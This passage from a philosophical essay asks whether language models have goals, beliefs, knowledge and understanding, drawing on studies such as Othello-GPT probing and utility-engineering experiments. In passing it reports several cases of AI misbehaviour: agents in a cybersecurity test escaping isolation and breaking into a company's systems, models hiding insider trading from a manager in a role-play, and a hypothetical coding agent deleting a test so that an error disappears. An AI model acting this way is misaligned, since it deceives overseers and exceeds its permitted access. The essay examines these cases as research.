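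Nobody knows what a real model's goals are, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer makes the outcome happen regardless of what the system does and checks whether its behaviour changes. They apply it to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it still went to the far right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A developer could test the coding agent the same way, by making the test pass while the charges are still wrong. If the agent then stops work, it was working to make the test pass.

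Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. In one test, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered yes, provided he wasn't allergic to aspirin. Under the definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept hinting at a yellow fruit when the user suggested an apple, but stopped once the user had mentioned a banana.

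In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same could be true of mentioning the ambulance, which also changes what a sensible continuation of the conversation would be.

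The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and leaves it off if the room will be warm anyway, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of minimal agency, but it is evidence of intentional agency only if there is independent reason to think the system has beliefs and values.

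### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers can also change a model's internal states without changing the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity linked to "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity linked to "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

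The model had chosen the words in the middle of the line partly because of where they led, which satisfies the "because" in the definition of minimal agency. This is also the kind of evidence representationalists want, since an internal state about a later word influenced the choice of earlier ones. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the prompt had asked for a rhyme. The experiment does not show that the model wants its lines to rhyme, just as finding a destination stored in a route planner would not show that the planner wants to go there.

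### Does it do its best?

If a model has a goal, one would expect it to use its abilities in pursuing it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far it does so with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model would build a tower 15 cm tall by choosing at random and 18 cm tall by using its full ability, and it actually builds one 17 cm tall. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as it can, so the score separates effort from ability.

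In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. Each measurement of a block's height contained random error, but the instructions allowed repeated measurements. The researchers also tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, and simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of equal height, and build them while the software changed 20% of its actions at random and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

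All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below its ability.

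A model that has goals could still score low. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models were difficult to test systematically because they often made up the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little from the scores about current agents trained on long tasks.

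### Are its preferences coherent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that no prompt had supplied. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. As models got larger, a *utility function*, which places all the outcomes on a single scale of value, predicted their choices better, and the researchers could estimate its values more accurately from the models' internal states.

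The scales included preferences that probably no developer wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Their method obscures some of the instability. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked option A would appear indifferent even though it was ignoring the content. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what a model tends to prefer on average, but it does not show that wording has no effect on a given occasion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a clear difference between being coherent about the economic content of a choice and being unaffected by irrelevant features of the question.

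Other tests have found less coherence. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on trade-offs about AI systems themselves, including shutdown, deletion and capability restrictions. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off behaviour and only five (10.4%) showed meaningful coherence.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested models on graded series of options. For example, a model that prefers saving 100 people to saving 50, and 50 to 10, should favour saving people over a fixed alternative more strongly as the number saved increases. An ordered trend appeared in 77.2% of the tests, but the models kept strictly to the order only 59.5% of the time on average. They generally lean in a consistent direction without having the precise ranking that a utility function implies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*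 (2026) suggests that this may be because a model's choices mix several rankings.

A ranking also counts as a desire only if it affects what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' rankings affect their work. They first derived rankings for seven models and used them to correctly predict 94.4% of choices held back for checking. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

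Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to work hard won 76.8%, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which the prompt promised nothing. If the models had treated the sponsor as a fiction, no promised outcome should have mattered, but the harmful ones did. The models' reluctance to help harmful causes thus had some effect on their work, while their rankings of countries and policies had no effect that the judges could detect.

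In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) got more positive results by making 20 models do, or at least begin, the task they chose. When choosing between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Their favourite and least favourite types of question were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A 600-point gap means that a model would choose its favourite over its least favourite about 97% of the time.

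Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. But the models might be imitating people, who often write about hating dull work. Among question types, the models most preferred those the researchers had written to elicit what models produce when free to write anything. This could reflect a taste for the subject or only a tendency to choose the option that leads to the most probable text. Still, these choices determined what the models did next, so they are better evidence of action dispositions than answers about imaginary parrots.

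### An actor with no face of its own?

One explanation for the mixture of order and disorder is that the preferences belong to characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model has learned from text by and about countless people, and it continues a conversation as some suitable character would. If the character says it fears being switched off, it does so because such characters say such things, which doesn't show that anything in the system is afraid. At any moment the conversation fits many possible characters, and the model has not settled on one. Their example is a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

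*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a controlled version of this game. Two open-weight models were shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, their answers were spread over all ten options, although the text up to that point had been identical each time. If the prompt instead gave them a secret choice, they reported it almost without fail. The models could retain a secret choice they were given, but telling them to make one did not create a particular choice to report. In the rhyming experiment, by contrast, the model contained a plan before any words expressed it. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model has formed an intention.

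Shkolnikov also tested whether a character's goal explains its behaviour. The models played Alpha, a trading system that has used inside information and has to report to its manager. When concealing the tip protected the gains, telling Alpha that its objective was to maximise returns made one model 12 percentage points more inclined to conceal it and the other 9 points. If the objective were guiding the models, the effect should have reversed when concealment lost money. It shrank to 3 and 4 points but didn't reverse, so the models may have been acting the part of a greedy trader without working out what would make money. The result is tentative, because checks of whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below standard.

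The role-play view fits a base model well, since a base model will continue as any character the text suggests. It is less clear that the view fits a chat assistant, because companies train the assistant to keep the same character across millions of conversations. A barrister who argues for whichever side hires her is playing a role, but if she argued for the same side at home, with strangers, and even when she lost clients over it, people would say she believed what she was arguing.

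By this standard, training a steady character weakens the role-play view, but more for some apparent goals than for others. Wang and colleagues found similar preferences in 20 models from ten companies, which would be odd if each preference belonged to a character that one prompt happened to call up. The models' reluctance to help harmful causes affected their work, but their ranking of countries did not, so the ranking looks more like something the character says when asked.

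Users can still talk an assistant into other roles, and small changes in wording greatly affect its behavior. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, one model was more likely to conceal the tip when the manager did not already know about it, by 59 percentage points when the question was phrased positively but only 8 when it was phrased negatively. An interpretationist would want a steadier pattern before calling concealment one of the model's goals.

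### Does the goal have to come from inside?

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. He argues that training and the prompt already fully explain what a model does, so there is no need to suppose that it has an objective of its own, even if its behaviour is perfectly steady. In his view, bacteria and Venus flytraps can have agency without intelligence, because a persistent internal state organises their behaviour and their surroundings do not fully specify that state. He thinks an engineered system might need to learn by interacting with the physical world to become an agent in this sense.

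He applies this to an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents adapted over long runs and exchanged messages. But the task prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the models, returning results and storing their state. Shkolnikov regards the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious agency in the models. He says that if an agent stops pursuing a task when engineers remove that software, its persistence came from the software.

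As with Barandiaran and Almendros, an obvious reply is that human goals have outside causes too. Even hunger came from evolution, so if having an outside cause disqualified a goal, nobody would have any goals of their own. Shkolnikov could answer that a woman whose parents made her learn the piano may go on playing long after they stop asking, while a coding agent stops working on delivery charges when the task ends. This difference is real, but it concerns how long a goal lasts and what else it connects to rather than where it came from. That standard is close to Butlin's requirement that a system be able to revise its goals so that they fit together.

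Persistence isn't entirely missing from language models either. The developer who wrote the delivery program may also stop caring about it when her contract ends, but her wish to earn a living and do good work lasts. The tendencies that training left in a model's weights, such as helpfulness and a reluctance to cause harm, are the closest equivalent, and they are present at the start of every session. They came from the company that trained the model, but the developer's wish to do good work may also have come from someone else, such as a teacher. A stronger reason to doubt that a model has goals of its own is that its tendencies are inconsistent and it has shown little ability to revise them by its own efforts.

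Intention may not require a goal of one's own. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead, but allows the objective behind it to come from outside. Ward and colleagues' definition likewise depends on what an agent is trying to bring about, regardless of who gave it that aim. So if the coding agent deleted the test to make the error go away, it could have done so intentionally even though all its goals came from someone else.

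## Does knowledge require agency?

Some philosophers who deny that language models are agents conclude that the models know nothing either. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue this most directly in *LLMs don't know anything*, writing that because language models are not agents, they are "in no position to do or know anything". They think a language model is like a map, which does not know the way home even if a walker gets home by reading it, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use the model. If they are right, no experiment on a model's answers could show that it knows anything.

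Two lines of reasoning lead from "not an agent" to "knows nothing". The *argument from belief* runs as follows:

1. To know something, one has to believe it.
2. An internal state is a belief only if it helps to guide what its owner does.
3. A language model does nothing, because it is not an agent.
4. So a language model has no beliefs and knows nothing.

The first two premises are close to common sense. A man who has read that the ice is thin, but doesn't believe it, does not know that it is thin. If he claims to believe it and then walks across the ice for no reason, we doubt his claim.

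The *argument from credit* comes from virtue epistemology, a theory of knowledge that Ernest Sosa and John Greco developed. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot may hit the target only by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. In the same way, a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's ability. Greco says that the knower deserves credit for getting it right. Applied to language models, the argument is:

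1. To know something is to get it right through one's own ability.
2. Only an agent can get things right through its own ability.
3. A language model is not an agent.
4. So a language model knows nothing.

Goddu and colleagues' claim that the knowledge belongs to the maker and the user resembles this argument, though they do not cite Sosa or Greco.

Both arguments depend on the premise that a language model is not an agent, which Butlin and others reject. The premise is most plausible for a chat assistant that has no tools and only answers questions. But such an assistant may know things without being an agent if either argument has another weak premise.

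### A board inside the network

Activity in one part of a neural network affects activity in other parts, so researchers can check whether the network uses information about the world. A printed map contains such information but does nothing with it.

They have done this most thoroughly with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. So working out which moves are legal requires knowing the current colour of the discs, but a list of moves gives only the squares where players put them.

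Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from such lists. They gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are next to each other. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, they trained it again without games that began with one particular move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

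They then looked for the board inside the network using a *probe*, a separate small network that receives only Othello-GPT's internal activity and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The probe therefore could not have computed the position by itself.

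A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped. They repeatedly applied this rule:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activity at one layer, p(x) is the probe's reading of it, and B′ is the altered board. L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Each step moves x in the direction that brings the reading closer to B′. They had to do this at several layers in turn, because later layers otherwise drew on unaltered information and undid part of the change. Othello-GPT's predictions then shifted to fit the altered board, although the list of moves was the same.

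One doubt was that the probe might be doing some of the computing itself, since a linear probe, which can do little, was wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) followed up with a linear probe that classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Its accuracy exceeded 99% from the end of the fourth layer onward, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. The information had been in a simple form, but not the one the researchers first looked for.

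### A collection of local rules

Othello-GPT works out the board differently from a careful human player. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, found that it uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One applies when a player has just put a disc on A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right, but the rule also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The researchers thought it unlikely that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but could not rule it out.

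Singh and colleagues found that short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in one layer well. They also switched off the neurons that matched a particular pattern of discs. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, against 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures exclude squares near the centre, where the results were less clear. The neurons thus contribute to the prediction in the way the rules suggest, but the probability usually fell much less than this, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

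The network uses local rules to compute the board position, and the result is accurate and affects the moves it predicts, so the rules do not show that the board inside the network is an illusion. Someone who multiplies using memorised tables and a few tricks still knows that seven eights are fifty-six. The mistaken A4 rule even helps to show that the network has representations, since representations must be capable of being wrong. If an internal state marks a square as the opponent's when it isn't, the network can predict an illegal move, which training penalised.

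The rules Othello-GPT learned limit what it can be said to know. Many of them apply only to particular squares, so they would be little help on a larger board, whereas a person who knows the rules of Othello could play on one immediately. Othello is also a tiny world with exact rules, and Othello-GPT is a large network for the task. A model trained on ordinary text has to deal with a far messier world, and with texts that are often wrong about it.

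The argument from belief is compatible with all of these findings. Othello-GPT learned from random moves and has no tendency to play to win, so it's hard to see what it could want. Its representation of the board affects its output, but many states in the human nervous system affect a person's behavior and we wouldn't call them beliefs, such as those that keep a person's balance.

### What would make it a belief?

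Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to say what else is needed. To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, one can offer her a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, and see which she takes. This does not work on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they give four conditions for calling it belief-like:

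- *Accuracy*: the state is usually right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as well-known facts.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence should make no difference.
- *Uniformity*: it works the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
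- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, in determining what to output.

All four are matters of degree. Accuracy is not enough by itself, as an experiment shows. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activity, and the probes did well. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently been detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

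Researchers can easily add negations to a test, but it is harder for them to tell whether a probe detects what is true, what is easy to verify online, or what most Westerners believe. They need well-established facts to test the probe, and these usually have all three properties. Designing a probe to look for coherence does not solve the problem, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. A probe of this kind by Burns and colleagues was also fragile.

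A bad probe is not evidence that a model has no beliefs. Other findings concern the models more directly. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. They treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. But they require uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, and a mind could track truth in different ways for different kinds of statements without being any less of a mind. Incoherence would be more damaging to the case for beliefs, because if a model's internal state marked both a sentence and its negation as true, there would be no good answer to which it believed.

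Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any current model meets their conditions. They think that if none does, it would not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

### Does producing text count as acting?

The condition of use matters most for the argument from belief, because it is Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the idea that beliefs guide action. They imagine a user who is going out in the rain and asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false, and the model recommends the newspaper. This change would be evidence that the state had been guiding the model's answer.

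Whether it had been guiding an *action* depends on what the argument means by "does". If any output that internal states control counts as something the model does, then a model that recommends an umbrella does something, and the premise that it does nothing is false. If only intentional action counts, the premise may be true. But intentional agency requires beliefs, so someone who says that a model is not an intentional agent because it has no beliefs cannot then use its lack of agency to show that it has no beliefs.

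One can avoid the circle by arguing that models fail to be agents for some other reason, such as having no goals. This reply is serious because a belief guides action only together with a goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model that aimed to deceive as much as one that aimed to inform, but would lead the two to say different things. The argument from belief then depends on whether models have goals, and the evidence on that is mixed, so the argument cannot quickly show that models know nothing.

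A believer also doesn't need to be able to act at the moment. A completely paralysed patient can believe that her nurse is late, and would call for the nurse if she could. Similarly, if engineers connected the chat assistant to an online shop, the state behind "take the umbrella" might help to order one. An opponent can reply that a digital map would also guide a car if engineers connected it to the steering, but this doesn't mean that the map had beliefs all along, because the disposition to steer belongs to the whole car.

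The assistant combines information about rain, umbrellas and the user's wish to stay dry to arrive at a recommendation, whereas the map needs other software to do the equivalent work. This makes the assistant's states more like beliefs than the map's contents are, but using information isn't enough for belief, since a thermostat does that too. The case for belief is stronger when the same state contributes to many different outputs and combines with many other states, as the information about umbrellas would if it also affected the assistant's packing lists and its answers about the history of silk.

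Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models had no robust ways of changing the world to suit their aims. That is still true of an assistant that only answers questions, unless one counts its influence on the people who read the answers. But it is no longer true of a coding agent, which may read that a server is full, free some space and check the result. The information guides something very like an action, however "action" is defined, so anyone who denies that the agent has beliefs needs a reason other than an inability to act.

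### Who gets the credit?

When a chat assistant correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the people who wrote the texts it learned from and the engineers who built and trained it have all contributed. Goddu and colleagues would give these people and the user all of the credit. That seems right for an abacus, since the user has to know how to move the beads to get the right answer.

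Othello-GPT is harder to treat this way. Its makers knew how to play Othello, but they did not put the rule about A4 into the network, and other researchers later had to discover it. The network also succeeded when a quarter of all games were missing from its training, which suggests a general ability, more than a store of other people's games. The ability came from training, but people's abilities and goals also have outside causes, and we still credit a person who solves a puzzle.

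The credit theory also has a well-known difficulty with human knowledge. A visitor asks a stranger the way to the station and gets the right answer. Her belief is true mostly because of what the stranger knows, yet she now knows where the station is. Defenders usually reply that she contributes something by being sensible about whom to ask and what to believe. If they are right, an assistant would have to do something similar to deserve credit for answering "Canberra". It learned from texts of very uneven quality, and it would need to favour the reliable ones over those that repeat a common error. Questions to which the popular answer is wrong could help test whether it does. The Canberra question is a small test of this kind, because many people think the capital of Australia is Sydney.

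Getting something right through ability does not always require much agency either. Sosa distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which needs only a true belief that results from ability, from *reflective knowledge*, which also needs some grasp of one's own reliability. A dog that has just seen where its owner put a ball has animal knowledge of where the ball is, without having to decide to believe it.

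The dog is still an agent in other ways, so Goddu and colleagues could say that only an agent's abilities can produce beliefs. A thermometer is also right because of how it works, but we do not say that it knows the temperature. On Sosa's account, it lacks a belief that could be true or false. The premise that only an agent can succeed through its own ability therefore depends mostly on the idea that only agents have beliefs, so the argument from credit also has the weaknesses of the argument from belief.

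The view that all the knowledge belongs to makers and users faces a further difficulty. Suppose an assistant combines the results of two scientific papers and gives a correct answer that nobody had before. Goddu and colleagues could consistently say that nobody knows the answer until a person reads and checks it, just as nobody knows the temperature that a thermometer records on an empty mountain. But the assistant was not passing on an answer that someone already had, so how it combined the papers has to be part of the explanation of why the answer was right.

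### A separate concept for language models

Goddu and colleagues were replying to a 2024 paper by Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, who tried to describe what language models know without assuming that it is the same as what people know. Yildirim and Paul distinguish *instrumental knowledge* from *worldly knowledge*. As Goddu and colleagues summarise the distinction, instrumental knowledge is success at generating the next token in a particular domain of tasks, such as summarising documents. Worldly knowledge is the kind people have of real things and processes. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models have instrumental knowledge and may have some worldly knowledge too. They argue that appropriate outputs are evidence that a model has inferred the structure of its task, and that this structure may reflect causes in the real world. They concede that the idea requires "a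 leap of faith".

The distinction makes it possible to study what a model can do without first deciding whether it is an agent or has beliefs. But instrumental knowledge leaves out much of what people normally mean by knowledge. We often explain a correct answer by saying that the person knew it, which explains nothing if knowing just is answering correctly. Success at a task may also have little to do with truth. A model could be excellent at writing horoscopes, and so have instrumental knowledge of horoscopes, without correctly predicting anything about anyone's future.

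Success alone also cannot distinguish a language model from Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Real language models work differently. Millière and Buckner point out that they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But to say why this difference matters, we have to look at how a system succeeds, as Yildirim and Paul begin to do when they ask what structure a model has inferred.

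Goddu and colleagues object that psychologists already use the term "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They think language models cannot learn anything comparable by prediction. In their example, someone sees coloured lights on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. She can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is the cause, or what would change the sequence. They argue that people get the idea of a cause from acting and from watching others act, and that no amount of prediction can replace this.

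Even if they are right about causes, their example does not support the claim that a predictor knows nothing. The woman watching the wall knows that green comes next, but she doesn't know why. The example also fits a base model better than a model trained by reinforcement learning, whose situation is closer to the rat's than to hers.

### Knowing, storing or neither

An atlas stores the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nobody thinks the atlas knows it. Blockhead would store this fact in a separate entry for each way of asking, so if someone changed one entry to "Sydney", the others would stay the same.

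One can test whether the chat assistant is any different by asking about the fact in several ways. Is Sydney the capital? Is it true that Canberra is not the capital? In which city would a new ambassador to Australia expect to work? Consistently correct answers would suggest that the assistant uses the same piece of information for all of them, though it might have learned each answer separately. To check, researchers could change the internal state that seems to carry the information, as Li and colleagues did with a single disc, and see whether the answers all change together.

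Information does not have to be in use to count as knowledge. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights, which last, from its activations, which are temporary and depend on the text it is processing. When nobody is asking about Australia, the name of its capital is present only in the weights. But a sleeping geographer still knows the capital, because the right question would bring it to mind. A harder case is something a user tells the assistant, such as her dog's name. The assistant can use the name for the rest of the conversation, but without a memory system it won't have the name in the next one. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief has to be over time. Someone with severe amnesia can plausibly know a name for ten minutes, so it seems that knowledge can be short-lived.

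If the assistant passed these tests, it would do more than store the fact. Whether it would *know* the fact depends on what belief requires. If a reliable state that guides many different answers is enough, the assistant has something like Sosa's animal knowledge. If a belief also has to work together with the believer's own desires, the assistant may have no beliefs, in which case it would not know the fact. It would still have accurate information that it could use. Ordinary language has no good word for this because, until recently, almost everything that could use information so flexibly was a person or an animal.

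The result may also vary between facts. An assistant could pass every test about Canberra but give the correct date of an obscure treaty only when the question resembles a sentence in its training data. If someone rephrased the question, it might accept a different date. It would then have a much better claim to know the capital of Australia than the date of the treaty.

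## Does understanding require agency?

A tourist may know to reply "prego" when an Italian thanks her but not know what the word means. A chat assistant might likewise answer every question about Canberra correctly without understanding any of them. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested that such an assistant lacks a grasp of what speakers are trying to do, concern for how things turn out, or the experience of trying things and seeing what happens. All of these are closely connected with agency. If understanding depends on them, a system that never acts may be unable to understand anything.

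### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. He is brilliant at detecting statistical patterns, but he knows no English and has never seen the islands. Over time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

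Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used to say. A takes this as meaningful because people who write English usually mean something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because he doesn't know what bears or sticks are. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

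The argument behind the story depends on a definition of meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i, and to understand e is to work out i. The listener does this by combining the standing meaning of the words, which is the same whenever anyone uses them, with what she knows about the situation. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants him to put a hand inside his coat. Intents concern things outside language, such as coats and bears. The octopus has only ever received expressions, so he has no way to work out the intents paired with them.

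Bender and Koller make the same point with computer programs. Suppose engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never show it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. The meaning of a Java program is the way it turns inputs into outputs, and the training data contained no outputs. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair, and their point is that it is unfair because the model never received what it would need to pass.

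Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, because people constantly say new things and he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. *The Singleton Fallacy* objected in 2021 that he might do much better if he had also spent twenty years reading all the text that passed through a transatlantic internet cable. He still couldn't recognise a stick, but he might give A sensible advice about using one against a bear. Current chat assistants support this objection, since they usually give reasonable advice about bears. This doesn't prove that they understand the advice, but Bender and Koller can no longer rely on the octopus's failure to support their argument.

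### Whose intentions?

The octopus is a strange example for arguing that understanding requires agency. He is an agent by almost any standard, since he gets lonely, cuts a cable and sets out to deceive someone, yet he still doesn't understand A. *The Singleton Fallacy* adds that anyone who joins a conversation out of loneliness must already want to communicate and have some idea of what communication is.

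Bender and Koller's definition requires a listener to recognise other people's intentions, which she can do without trying to convey anything herself. Many grandchildren of immigrants have never spoken their grandparents' language but understand everything their grandparents say in it. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it shows only that the speaker must be an agent.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They also reject the reply that a model can do without these intentions by deferring to how other speakers use the words.

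*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) proposes testing whether a model's words meet the conditions in our best theories of how language gets its meaning, rather than whether the model has meaningful mental states. On many of these theories, a word's meaning comes from how a community uses it. A child who reads a Latin inscription aloud produces a meaningful sentence, although she isn't trying to tell anyone anything.

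But the child doesn't understand the inscription, so words can have a meaning that the person producing them does not grasp. The grandchildren, by contrast, understand words they never produce. Whether a model's outputs mean anything is therefore a separate question from whether it understands its users.

Another reply is that models can have communicative intentions. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker who means something intends to affect a hearer, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Some philosophers conclude that models cannot do this, because they cannot form intentions about anyone's mental states. Critics answer that Grice's account is implausible even for people. A toddler who holds out her cup and says "more" is surely communicating, but she probably isn't thinking about what her father will recognise about her intentions. On a less demanding account,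 a speaker need only choose words for their effect on a hearer. GPT-4 came close to this in Ward and colleagues' experiment, when it hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said "banana", although the prompt had given it that aim.

Bender and Koller could also answer the objection in *The Singleton Fallacy* that, on their view, a scripted chatbot would count as understanding more than a capable language model. A chatbot that phones a restaurant to book a table recognises intentions only by sorting replies into a few categories written by its programmers, so it has no general ability to work out what people want. If the restaurant said it was closed for a funeral, for example, the script might have no category for this. The objection therefore works only against the view that any link between words and intents is enough for understanding, and Bender and Koller could require a flexible link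 instead.

A better lesson from *The Singleton Fallacy* is that there are several kinds of understanding. Suppose a woman carrying a heavy box shouts "door!" at a bystander, and he answers, "Yes, it is." He knows the word and can recognise a door, but he hasn't understood that she wants him to open it. If he had understood but had both arms in plaster, he still couldn't do as she asked. Understanding an instruction obviously requires an ability to act if it means being able to carry the instruction out, but not obviously if it means using the word coherently, picking out the right object or seeing what the speaker wants.

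### Words that are about something

A model may still need some connection between its words and the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition only leads to more symbols she can't read.

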